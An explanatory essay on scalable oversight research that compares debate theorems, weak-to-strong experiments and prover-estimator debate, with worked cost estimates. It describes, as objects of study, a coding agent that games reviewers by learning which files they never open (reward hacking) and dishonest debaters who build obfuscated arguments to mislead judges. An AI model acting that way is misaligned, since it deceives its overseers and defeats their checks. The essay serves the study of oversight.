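# Formal theory and empirical iteration in AI oversight research: which better predicts what will scale

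## Scalable oversight and two styles of studying it

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems accurately on tasks that are too hard or too long for the supervisor to check unaided. It is needed because developers train AI models partly on judgements of their work. A person, or a program standing in for one, scores the model's output, and training pushes the model towards output that scores well. If the scores are wrong in some consistent way, the model learns the error.

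Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software on its own, submits a change of 40,000 lines across several hundred files, and a reviewer has one afternoon to check it. The tests pass, but the agent wrote some of them. The change may contain a line that skips a permission check when two requests arrive at once. A careful team could probably find that line in a month, but nobody will spend a month on one training example. The reviewer opens a few files, sees tidy code and approves the change. That approval rewards the agent for writing tidy code in the files that reviewers tend to open.

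*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes the same point with the example of a long legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, yet paying experts to read a whole contract for a single training label is infeasible. Labellers may also lack the skill to judge a task, even a short one. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh points out that ordinary supervised learning relies on the labeller knowing more than the learner, which becomes less true as models improve.

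### Debate, weak-to-strong training and AI feedback

In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, whose verdict serves as the training reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic zero-sum game. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A human reads the exchange and picks a winner. For the code change, one debater might answer that it is safe to merge, while the other answers that it is not and names a function. The first explains why the function is harmless, and the second points to the one place where the explanation fails. They continue until they disagree about only a few lines, which the reviewer can read without looking at the rest. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues thought experiments should determine whether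 the claim holds in any particular setting.

Weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor as weak as it was. A strong model trains on a weaker model's labels, and the hope is that it picks up the task behind the labels without copying the mistakes in them. This is less odd than it sounds. The strong model may have seen thousands of missing permission checks in the text and code it first trained on, so that even flawed labels could be enough to draw the knowledge out. When the student does end up better than its teacher, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study it as an analogy, with the weak model in the place of a human supervisor. The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

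PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the same strong model's performance when it trains on true labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human preference labels with an AI's judgements. The coding agent writes two versions of a change, a second model reads both against written instructions and picks the better one, and many such choices make up the reward. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is a well-known early version that uses a list of principles as the instructions. The method is cheap and can cover far more work than people could read, but somebody still has to find out whether the second model judges well.

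Ansh sorts oversight methods by where they intervene. Debate is meant to make the supervisor stronger, while weak-to-strong training is meant to get good behaviour from the student even when the supervisor is weak. He sees the two as a single research direction and wants researchers to mix them freely and test each against the other.

### Theorems and test beds

Researchers have studied these methods in two quite different ways.

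The theoretical style begins by replacing the real situation with a mathematical model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the debaters and the judge as Turing machines, the standard idealisation of a computer, and human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to each query. They then define success as completeness, meaning that an honest party can win with a correct claim, and soundness, meaning that a dishonest party can only rarely win with a false one. Finally, they prove that a particular protocol has both properties within some budget, in this case a number of human judgements that stays fixed however long the task gets.

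The result applies only if the proof's assumptions hold. The main one is that the debaters can write out their reasoning in a form that people could check, given enough time and care. If a model reaches its answers by hunches it cannot spell out, the theorem is still true but does not apply. This is a real concern. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both debate papers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that people and models often guess the answer first and write the justification afterwards.

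The empirical style begins with a test bed, a small, cheap setting where the researchers know the right answers and can hide them from the method being tested. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) supervise one with four billion. The three yes-or-no tasks were judging chat replies, mathematical solutions and computer programs. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand to get a baseline, and then a team of AI agents searched for better methods.

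They picked that pair of models partly because the difference in ability was large, and partly because each training run took under two hours. Short runs matter because this style of research depends on measuring, changing the method and measuring again. Researchers also adjust the test bed. Wen and colleagues, for instance, balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, because otherwise a model could have guessed the label from the difficulty alone. The result is a number for particular models on particular data, which leaves open how far it generalizes.

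### Who has done which

It would be convenient if theory belonged to Google DeepMind and experiments to OpenAI and Anthropic. The history is messier than that.

Debate began with a May 2018 OpenAI paper that contained both a theorem and an experiment. In the experiment, two players saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels, one at a time, to an image classifier that could not see the rest. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the player arguing for the true digit won on 88.9% of the images, even though the opponent could choose whichever false digit worked best. This is something like a best case, because the players were search programs with full access to the classifier. Recognizing digits is also a much simpler task than reviewing code.

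Irving was still at OpenAI in April 2019, the date on his slides for *Safety at OpenAI* (2019). While there, he hired Beth Barnes to study debates between people. She had them argue over physics problems, found ways for the dishonest side to win, changed the rules and ran the debates again. Barnes studied debate purely by iteration, although the method is now better known for its theorems.

By July 2022 Irving led the scalable alignment team at DeepMind, and in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) he said debate was still the agenda. The projects he described were experiments, though. In one, a language model searched for questions that made another model misbehave. In another, a model called GopherCite was trained to support its answers with quotations, which would give debaters more checkable facts on which to end an argument. He had not yet built the full system,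 with long debates over many rounds.

The theory paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, all three then at Google DeepMind, followed in November 2023. Irving left the next month for what is now the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to his *Reflections on AISI*, and started work there in April 2024. He has since co-founded a nonprofit with colleagues from the institute and from the alignment theory group Timaeus. It launched in June 2026 as Sequent, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*, and changed its name to Resolution two weeks later. Irving's 2018 co-authors had also moved on. Paul Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center by the time AXRP (2021) interviewed him, and Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic.

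Weak-to-strong research moved between companies in much the same way. It started on OpenAI's superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who both co-wrote the paper by Burns and colleagues. Both had resigned by the end of May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike went to Anthropic, and his announcement, quoted in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024), listed weak-to-strong generalization among his new team's subjects. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who also co-wrote the OpenAI paper, later co-wrote the April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen and colleagues.

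### Research taste

Research taste probably explains who does which kind of work better than where they are employed does. It is a researcher's judgement about which questions, methods and kinds of evidence are worth pursuing. The founders of Resolution describe it as knowing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Researchers develop taste slowly, through experience and close mentoring.

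One old disagreement shows what a difference in taste looks like. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei argued at a blackboard, in 2018 or 2019, about whether good behaviour would carry over as models grew. Amodei's view was that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would generalise to more of it. Irving expected some sort of break between human-level and superhuman systems, and all the available data came from the near side of it. (This is Irving's recollection, and he now runs research at an organisation whose selling point is theory.)

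Irving traces some of his distrust to Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After his team trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Researchers who keep thinking about that episode will want arguments that depend less on generalisation, such as proofs, while those who have watched bigger models and better data fix one problem after another will want to run the next experiment. Irving attributes the labs' preference for experiments to decades of machine learning in which experiments kept working.

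Wen and colleagues are sceptical of the whole idea of research taste. They argue that if taste can only be measured by how well the chosen directions turn out, research may need diversity more than taste. An elegant statistical model of the supervisor's errors could well do worse than training a model on its own outputs. Measuring taste by results at least makes it possible to check it against a track record.

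### Four meanings of "scale"

The track record that matters here is about which methods will scale, and people use that word for at least four different things.

Scaling can mean a wider capability gap, the difference in ability between the supervised system and its supervisor. For example, a coding agent may improve until it uses techniques its reviewer has never seen, while the reviewer stays the same. Researchers usually have to imitate this gap. Irving and colleagues showed the debaters information that the judge could not see, using a difference in knowledge to stand in for a difference in reasoning ability. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments paired a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with the far stronger GPT-4. Ansh notes that debate and weak-to-strong experiments are hard to compare because a model as weak as GPT-2 cannot follow a debate at all, so the two have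 tended to cover gaps of different sizes.

Tasks can also get longer while the gap stays the same. A reviewer who handles 40 lines well may fail at 40,000, because checking takes more work and small errors accumulate over many steps. People can debate for hours and trade hundreds of points, whereas models in 2026 lost accuracy after a few turns, according to Irving in the 80,000 Hours interview. If he is right, we can learn little about long debates from experiments of that period, however strong the models were.

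A third meaning is stronger optimisation against the supervisor. A scoring rule may work well on a model that has never trained on it but fail badly after long training, because training reinforces whatever the rule overrates. The result is reward hacking, or scoring well on the measured reward without doing the intended task. A coding agent under this pressure, for example, would learn which files its reviewer never opens. Irving gives the example of a program that trains only to beat one fixed opponent at the board game Go. It learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player.

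Lastly, a method may have to move from a test bed to production training, where a company trains the models it releases. The models there are larger, the rewards are fuzzier, and a new method has to fit the existing training system. Wen and colleagues tried this with one of their better methods on Anthropic's training infrastructure and saw no gain beyond the noise.

Success on one of these measures does not imply success on another. A theorem may bound the judge's work on very long tasks without establishing that training will find the honest strategy. A high PGR for one pair of models does not establish what happens after much heavier training against the same weak labels.

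### What counts as a successful prediction

In this comparison of the two styles, a prediction succeeds if it was made in advance, others could check it, and it turned out to be right.

The first condition excludes explanations proposed after the result. In Barnes's experiments, some false arguments were so tangled that neither debater could locate the flaw. The mathematical account of this problem came later, so credit for the discovery goes to the experiments. A theorist who predicts that the problem will recur in stronger models is making a new prediction, which can earn separate credit.

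Some forecasts meet all three conditions but are still weak evidence for either camp. In the 2022 AXRP interview, Irving was "pretty confident" that some models would critique themselves, but less sure about the details of the scheme around them. He says all the leading labs now have models supervising models, so he was right, and fairly early. But it is hard to think of anyone in either camp who would have predicted otherwise, and the forecast doesn't help in choosing between protocols.

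A theorem yields a prediction about a trained model only when combined with the claim that its assumptions hold, or nearly hold, in real training. The founders of Resolution say they do not expect to prove guarantees for neural networks, the kind of system behind all current language models. They hope to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, and then to bring actual practice closer to those assumptions. Similarly, a PGR of 0.8 on a test bed is a measurement, and it becomes a prediction only when someone claims that another model, a longer task or a production run will give a similar result. Predictions of failure count equally, including a proof that no protocol of a certain kind can work, provided that somebody later tries such a protocol.

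## What doubly-efficient debate proves

The oldest theorem about debate, from the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, idealises the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI system may suggest an answer and the judge only has to check it, they can settle the (almost certainly larger) class NP, which includes questions such as whether a huge sudoku grid has a solution. If a second AI system may object, the judge can settle whether some answer survives every possible objection. Each extra round of argument lets the judge settle more questions. When the number of rounds may grow with the length of the question, debate between perfect players settles everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that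 a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponentially long.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. There are 97 primes below 512, so if she is honest about the lower half, she has to claim 76 for the upper half, which contains 75. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that claim too. After ten splits, they reach a single number that Alice counts as prime although it is not. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime, and doubling the range adds only one more round.

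But an honest Alice has to know the right count. For numbers of up to 200 bits, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, too many for any machine. They described their complexity arguments as "analogies only" and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. When the debaters are limited to ordinary computers, a dishonest one may also present an argument whose flaw nobody can find in time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem.

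### Why human judgement becomes an oracle

One might reasonably ask why a second debater is needed. Complexity theorists had already proved that a single untrusted prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE statement by answering a series of randomised questions (IP = PSPACE). The PCP theorem also gives a way to rewrite proofs of NP statements so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a decent chance of noticing an error.

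Both results require the problem to be stated in exact mathematical form. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to cover questions such as whether a contract clause is ambiguous. We can ask a person that question, but we cannot write down the formula the person uses to answer it. So they model human judgement as an oracle, which can only be queried.

The single-prover theorems fail when the prover and verifier can query an oracle. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved this for IP = PSPACE by asking whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A computer with little memory can go through the strings one at a time, so the question is in PSPACE. The verifier has time to query only a small fraction of them. With n = 30 there are about a billion strings, and a verifier that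 makes a million queries will check a typical string in fewer than one run in a thousand. If the oracle's answer on such a string is changed, the correct verdict flips, but in nearly every run the verifier gets the same answers as before, and whatever the prover said to convince it still works. The verifier must therefore be wrong about one of the two oracles. Chang and colleagues showed that this happens for almost every oracle whose answers are chosen by coin flips, so the counterexample is not contrived.

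In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow did the same for the PCP theorem. He built an oracle for which the evidence behind a yes answer is a string longer than the verifier may read, and rewriting the proof cannot avoid this. As an explanation, he proposed that the single-prover techniques depend on algebraic properties of ordinary computation that an arbitrary black box lacks.

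Two competing debaters avoid this difficulty. In the odd-or-even question, Alice says whether the total is odd, then does the same for each half, and Bob picks a half she is lying about. They keep halving until one string is left, and the judge queries the oracle once. The argument doesn't depend on how the oracle works, so it holds for any oracle. Complexity theorists call such a proof relativizing. This property is valuable for a theory of oversight because the proof needs no theory of how people make up their minds.

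Human judgement is much more structured than a set of coin flips, though. A method with only one AI system might exploit that structure, and the oracle results do not rule this out. They show only that the classical theorems cannot be used to prove that such a method works.

### Checking one step

The 2023 protocol keeps the competition between two debaters but no longer assumes that the honest one has unlimited computing power. It starts from a task that a person could carry out in T steps by following explicit instructions, some of which call for a human judgement. A claims that the outcome is yes, and B disputes it. A writes out the whole computation. B names one step that it claims A got wrong and the earlier passages that step depends on. The judge reads those passages, checks the step, and declares A the winner if the step is correct.

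The proof is short. If the true outcome is yes, an honest A writes the true transcript, and any step B names will pass. If the true outcome is no, a transcript that ends in yes must contain at least one step that does not follow, and an honest B can find it by running the computation and comparing. By Theorem 5.3, each honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs time of order T log T, not much more than the task itself requires. The judge needs time of order l log T, where l is the length of one question to the oracle. The number of oracle queries is constant, so a longer task needs no more human judgements.

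The protocol relies on cross-examination, which lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript and lets the participants question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate. Developers can easily arrange this for a language model by deleting the earlier messages from a copy's context. Without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead split the computation in half. Debater A supplies a snapshot of the computation's memory at the midpoint, and debater B chooses a half. The judge's work then grows with the size of the snapshots.

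How far can the reading shrink? In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, the measure is the number of bits the judge must inspect. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob names a faulty one, and the judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a billion gates this comes to 33 bits. They also proved that any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input needs at least about log₂ n, so the method is close to the best possible. (These debaters are all-powerful again, and there is no human oracle.)

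The judge has little to read only if the step being judged makes sense by itself. In a large code change, whether a permission check is safe may depend on twenty other files. The question must then include all of them, so l is large, and one judgement could take a reviewer all afternoon.

### When the judges disagree

People give different answers to the same question, so the second half of the 2023 paper makes the oracle random. Each query amounts to picking a person and recording a yes or a no. The debate goes through the task step by step.

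1. A states a probability p̂ that the step comes out as yes. If the step is a judgement call, p̂ should be the share of people who would say yes.
2. Separate copies of A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole part. If the result is no greater than p̂, the step counts as a yes.
3. B either lets the step stand or stops the debate. If B stops it, the judge collects r human answers to that one question, and A loses if the share of yes answers differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more.
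4. If B never objects, the outcome of the last step is the verdict.

The random numbers stop A from picking the answer that suits it whenever people disagree. Neither side can rig the sum if the other chooses honestly.

In the paper's example, a researcher wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. Suppose A discards a study and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. B disagrees and stops the debate. Human raters then look at that study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. No human reviews the rest of the literature. In a later version of the protocol, the researcher does not have to supply the plan.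 A proposes and justifies one, and B may attack the justification too.

A can still cheat by shifting every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and over a long task these shifts may add up. To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the task to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if every judgement probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K times ε. They illustrate the condition with a survey of n people. A few wrong responses barely change the average answer, so K is small for that task. It is large if the task is to determine whether an odd number of people said yes, because one wrong response reverses the result.

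Theorem 6.2 gives a protocol in which the judge makes O(K²) oracle queries, regardless of T. Completeness is 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time on either side. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict raises that minimum to 99%.

The Lipschitz condition is stricter than it looks, as the legal contract that motivates the paper shows. A contract is sound only if every clause is. If every rater would approve each of 1,000 clauses, the whole contract is certain to pass, but if each approval rate falls to 99.9%, the chance that all 1,000 pass drops to about 37%. A shift of 0.001 per clause changes the result by 0.63, so K is at least 630. K² is then far larger than the number of clauses, and the judge would do better to read the whole contract. Writing the instructions so that several raters vote on each clause lowers K as long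 as most raters agree, because voting corrects the small errors. But somebody has to design the task that way, and voting helps much less on questions that divide people evenly.

### Twenty million judgements

"O(K²)" means at most some constant times K², and the notation hides the constant. In this case the protocol specifies it:

d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192 · d² · log 100

For a well-behaved task (K = 1), d is 150 and the natural logarithm is about 4.6, so r is roughly 19.9 million. The judge therefore has to collect about twenty million human judgements to settle one disputed step, which would take around 165 years of full-time work at a minute each. With K = 10, the judge needs two billion judgements.

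The judge needs a very large sample because A's stated probability must be correct to within 1/(4d), which here is 1/600. In the caffeine example, A's "three quarters" is accurate enough only if the raters' share falls between 74.83% and 75.17%. The proof requires the judge's sample to land within 1/1,200 of the true share, with at most a 2% chance of missing. An ordinary polling calculation for those figures gives a sample of about two million, which is smaller than the proof's inequality gives.

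Most of the constants seem chosen to make the proof tidy. For a false claim, the proof allows a 1/3 chance that the task goes wrong even when real people answer every question, plus 1/150 for undetected shading and 3/50 for unlucky samples, which add up to exactly 2/5. Rebalancing these allowances could make the protocol considerably more efficient.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* gives a second version of the proof, translating Theorem 6.2 into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean version takes its random numbers from outside the debate, counts only oracle queries as time, and uses different constants. The paper advises readers, "if unsure, trust the formalized constants". The figure of twenty million therefore applies to the protocol as printed, and the checked version will have a different one.

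Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced the Lean version as a fun exercise on a fairly simple theorem, and called the paper "just a baby step". When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether the 3/5 was a mark out of five, Irving explained that it was a probability of success and only had to exceed 1/2. Neither of them estimated how much human labelling would be needed.

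Still, the constant matters for using the theorem as a forecast. Carrying out the whole task with real people takes at most T judgements and gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time, which is slightly better than one run of the debate. With the paper's constants, debate is guaranteed to save human effort only when the task would otherwise need more than about twenty million judgements, and the caffeine review might need only a few thousand.

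In practice a developer would put most of the questions to a reward model, a program that imitates human raters and can answer twenty million times overnight. This avoids the need for so many human judgments, but it replaces the human oracle with one that makes the same mistakes every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list consistent mistakes on some of the queries as an open problem.

### What the theorem forecasts

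The asymptotic guarantee predicts that the number of human judgements per dispute stays flat as tasks get longer, provided K stays the same. We could test that by giving judges a fixed number of questions and lengthening the task tenfold and then a hundredfold. If accuracy fell, one of the assumptions would have to be false, since the proof is not in doubt. The theorem does not predict accuracy at any particular length, and a method with worse asymptotics could easily use fewer resources on every task people actually have.

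The assumption I would expect to fail first — if the protocol ran exactly as printed — is that debaters can predict human judgement.

With K = 1, the proof requires an honest debater's estimate to be within one part in 1,200 of the true share of raters at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may overstate AI systems' power here, and ask whether an approximately correct picture of human judgement would be enough for the debaters.

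As systems improve, debaters may also become unable to write out their reasoning in a checkable form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very powerful systems may carry out computations that have no human-checkable transcript of reasonable length, and their guarantee does not cover those computations.

The theorem also requires the human judge to be reliable enough that the task comes out right at least two thirds of the time when real people answer every question in it. The theorem still holds when people disagree or make random mistakes within that limit. But if most raters share a misconception about what makes a caffeine study flawed, A wins by predicting the misconception, and an honest B has no grounds for objecting.

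The theorem guarantees that a winning honest strategy exists and takes a feasible amount of computation, but training still has to find it. The guarantee is a reason to hope that self-play will do so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if training succeeds, the result should be a model that can argue honestly for the correct answer. That condition matters because after training, the developers run the debate without people and trust A's output unless B objects.

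The theorem directly addresses one of the four meanings of "scale", longer tasks. It covers a wider capability gap only where the stronger system's work still breaks down into steps that people can judge. For harder optimisation, the guarantee is strong inside the formal model, since the honest side wins against every possible strategy. But a real system under heavy training can also learn the raters' consistent mistakes, which count as truth in the model. The theorem yields no prediction about the move to production training.

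## Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater must write out a whole argument before anyone attacks it. For the 40,000-line code change, that means documenting every function thoroughly enough to answer in advance any objection a reviewer might raise. The original version of debate didn't require this work. The 2023 theorem does, because debates between people had run into the problem of obfuscated arguments.

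### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions before judges who were unlikely to know the answers. The questions concerned icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The first judges, hired online, were often not attentive enough, so the researchers began to accept only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

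Barnes and Christiano changed the rules of debate to counter dishonest debaters' tactics, but one tactic survived every change. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers imposed a fixed structure of claims and objections. When debaters made ambiguous statements and settled on a convenient meaning later, the researchers added cross-examination. Because a human debater can't be copied at the moment of a disputed statement, a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point answered instead.

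In an obfuscated argument, a debater defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that is about as likely to be true as not. The debater asserts both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but anyone who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, using new statements in place of A, which gives four claims, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

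In the physics debates, the dishonest side chose subclaims that sounded relevant and that an honest debater might also have made. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but at the early branching points it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake. The honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being flawed.

A judge could not simply distrust obfuscated arguments, because honest ones looked similar. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement over a bottom-level claim was between "about 100%" and "96%", and the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can also claim that an honest argument contains a mistake somewhere.

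Barnes and Christiano offered worked examples but no win rates, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. They credit Irving and others with pointing out several years earlier that perfect play in a debate might take more computation than any debater has. The experiments showed that people arguing in ordinary language can frequently create this situation on purpose, which no complexity argument had established.

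Before this finding, they had hoped that debate could verify conclusions whose full justification was too large for anyone to write down. Afterward, they thought that people could essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. In complexity terms, their expectations fell from PSPACE to MA, which covers claims with a proof short enough to write out in full and check on an ordinary computer with access to random numbers.

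Doubly-efficient debate stays within a limit of this kind. In June 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explained that, for reasoning too long to write out, theorists wanted a debate that uses the AI system's own short computation as a guide to the long human-readable version and examines only a few parts of it. The natural ways of doing so run into obfuscated arguments, a problem that experimenters had already met and that theorists now had to solve.

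### A factor that neither side can find

In the standard example, a laptop can quickly test whether a 2,048-bit number is prime, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor one that is not.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether N is prime, where N is the product of two large primes that somebody else chose and then discarded. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the range of possible factors, up to the square root of N, into eight intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor. Bob runs a quick primality test and learns that N is not prime, so he knows that exactly one of the eight claims is false. Under the older recursive rules, he has to identify which one. If he could do that every time, he would find the factor after about 340 choices and break the RSA cryptosystem, which relies on this being infeasible. He therefore has to guess, with a one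 in eight chance of being right at each level. Alice cannot find the factor either, but she can make her argument without knowing it.

Barnes and Christiano used a similar example but did not expect it to cause trouble. An honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof about a primality test, so Bob's failure to find the factor means little. They saw nothing in the physics arguments that would help the honest debater in the same way.

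### The rounds of the new protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by changing the sceptical debater's task. In prover-estimator debate, which they first published in June 2025, Bob gives probabilities instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to find fault with those probabilities. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a simplified account of the rules, roughly as follows.

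1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that it is true. Alice receives a small opening reward, which is larger the more Bob agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account the ones before it on the list.
4. The protocol works out how likely Bob's new figures make the main claim, and compares this with his earlier figure. If the two differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, she pays him. "About right" scores nothing.
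5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the new claim, and they return to step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round a human judges the one claim that is left, and the protocol scores Bob's probability against that judgement.

Suppose first that Alice is honest and has written a sound code change. Bob, who is trying to cheat, gives it a 30% chance of being safe. Alice says this is too low and offers nine tests, of which a majority must pass. If Bob admits that each test very probably passes, his new figures imply that the change is almost certainly safe, and Alice wins about 0.7 of the stake. To stay consistent, he must deny this for several of the tests, and Alice then pursues one of those denials. Eventually Bob either tells the truth and contradicts himself, or has his claim checked by the human judge. The stakes rise each round so that this win outweighs any earlier losses for Alice.

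Exactly one of the dishonest Alice's eight intervals contains a factor, and Bob gives each interval a 7/8 chance of being free of factors. Alice has to choose an interval and say whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. Seven times in eight, her interval has no factor, and his probability was too low by 1/8. One time in eight, it has the factor, and his probability was too high by 7/8. If she always says "too low", she gains 7/8 × 1/8 and loses 1/8 × 7/8, so on average she gains nothing. Always saying "too high" also averages zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

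In prover-estimator debate, a debater can win by saying that an argument contains a mistake, even if they can't locate it. That answer had no hope of winning in the 2020 debates.

The price is that Bob can say it about honest arguments too.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.1, in the version of July 2026, has a part for each debater. The completeness part assumes that Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim that could come up. It also assumes that her argument is ρ-stable, meaning that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the main claim is off by at most ρ times ε. Under those assumptions, an honest Alice who faces a debate with d levels can expect a payoff of at least

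1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

The soundness part says that for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who holds her average winnings from false answers down to a small margin η. His strategy fits into a circuit of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²)

where n is the length of the question in bits, and each gate of the circuit may consult Alice's own strategy. This part does not need stability. If a true argument is too delicate, Bob can defeat it and the protocol wrongly rejects it, but a false argument does not pay on average, whether it is delicate or not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety.

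The soundness proof is based on computational indistinguishability. Suppose Alice has a list of subclaims, Bob's probabilities for them, and a set of yes-or-no answers that are either the true ones or drawn at random according to Bob's probabilities. If she cannot tell, on average over many questions, which kind of answers she has, then she cannot win by betting against Bob, because she could use any reliably profitable bet to tell the two apart. Bob therefore doesn't need to know the truth, as long as someone with Alice's abilities cannot detect what is wrong with his probabilities.

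Suppose Alice offers q = 8 subclaims at each of d = 5 levels, and ρ is 2. The full tree of subclaims has 8⁵ = 32,768 leaves, and a thorough human would have to judge all of them. A single debate visits one leaf. Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/2⁶, or 1/64, and the training signal takes on the order of ρ^d = 32 debates to appear, so it needs roughly 32 human judgements, far fewer than the 32,768 for the full tree.

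The bound on Bob's computation, however, is very large. With q = 8, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 16.8 million, which is 512 times the number of leaves in the tree. The margin η must be smaller than 1/64 for Alice's reward for honesty to exceed it, so the factor 1/η² is more than 4,096. With the remaining factors, the bound comes to about 14 trillion gates per bit of the question, not counting the constant hidden by the O notation, and each gate may involve running a large model.

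This is an upper bound from a proof, and a trained estimator might need far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether Bob needs anything close to it. The factor 2^(3q) also stays the same as the tree gets deeper. With eight subclaims per level, the number of leaves equals this factor at a depth of eight, and at a depth of twenty there are more than 10¹⁸ leaves, compared with about a million debates. Using three subclaims per level lowers the factor to 512, but then Alice can offer only three pieces of evidence for each claim.

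The paper calls Bob's effort "comparable" to Alice's. This is correct in complexity theory, where q stays fixed as the question grows, but a developer paying for the computers would probably not consider the two comparable.

### Arguments that one error can sink

Everything in the completeness guarantee depends on ρ, and ρ depends on how the subclaims support the main claim.

A mathematical proof is correct only if every step is, so its main claim is the AND of its subclaims. If all eight steps are correct, Bob can still give each a probability of 1 − ε and say that the errors never coincide. The chance that at least one step fails is then 8ε. In general, an AND of q subclaims has ρ = q, which eliminates the saving. With ρ = 8, a training signal again requires on the order of 8⁵ = 32,768 debates, and Alice's guaranteed payoff falls to one part in 262,144.

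Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence do better. In the paper's example, the subclaims are pieces of evidence about a drug, the majority decides the verdict, and ρ is 4. ρ has this value when, for instance, the verdict changes only if at least a quarter of the subclaims are wrong. Five levels then need about a thousand debates. For the code change, Alice would have to offer enough different tests that the case for it would hold even if Bob doubted any one of them.

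Barnes and Christiano had reached much the same condition in 2020 through experiments, without a theorem. They wrote that people could trust a large argument only if it was small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it had many flaws. Brown-Cohen and Irving, who acknowledge this precedent, quantify robustness and relate it to the computation required, but the earlier experimenters had already predicted which kinds of arguments would hold up.

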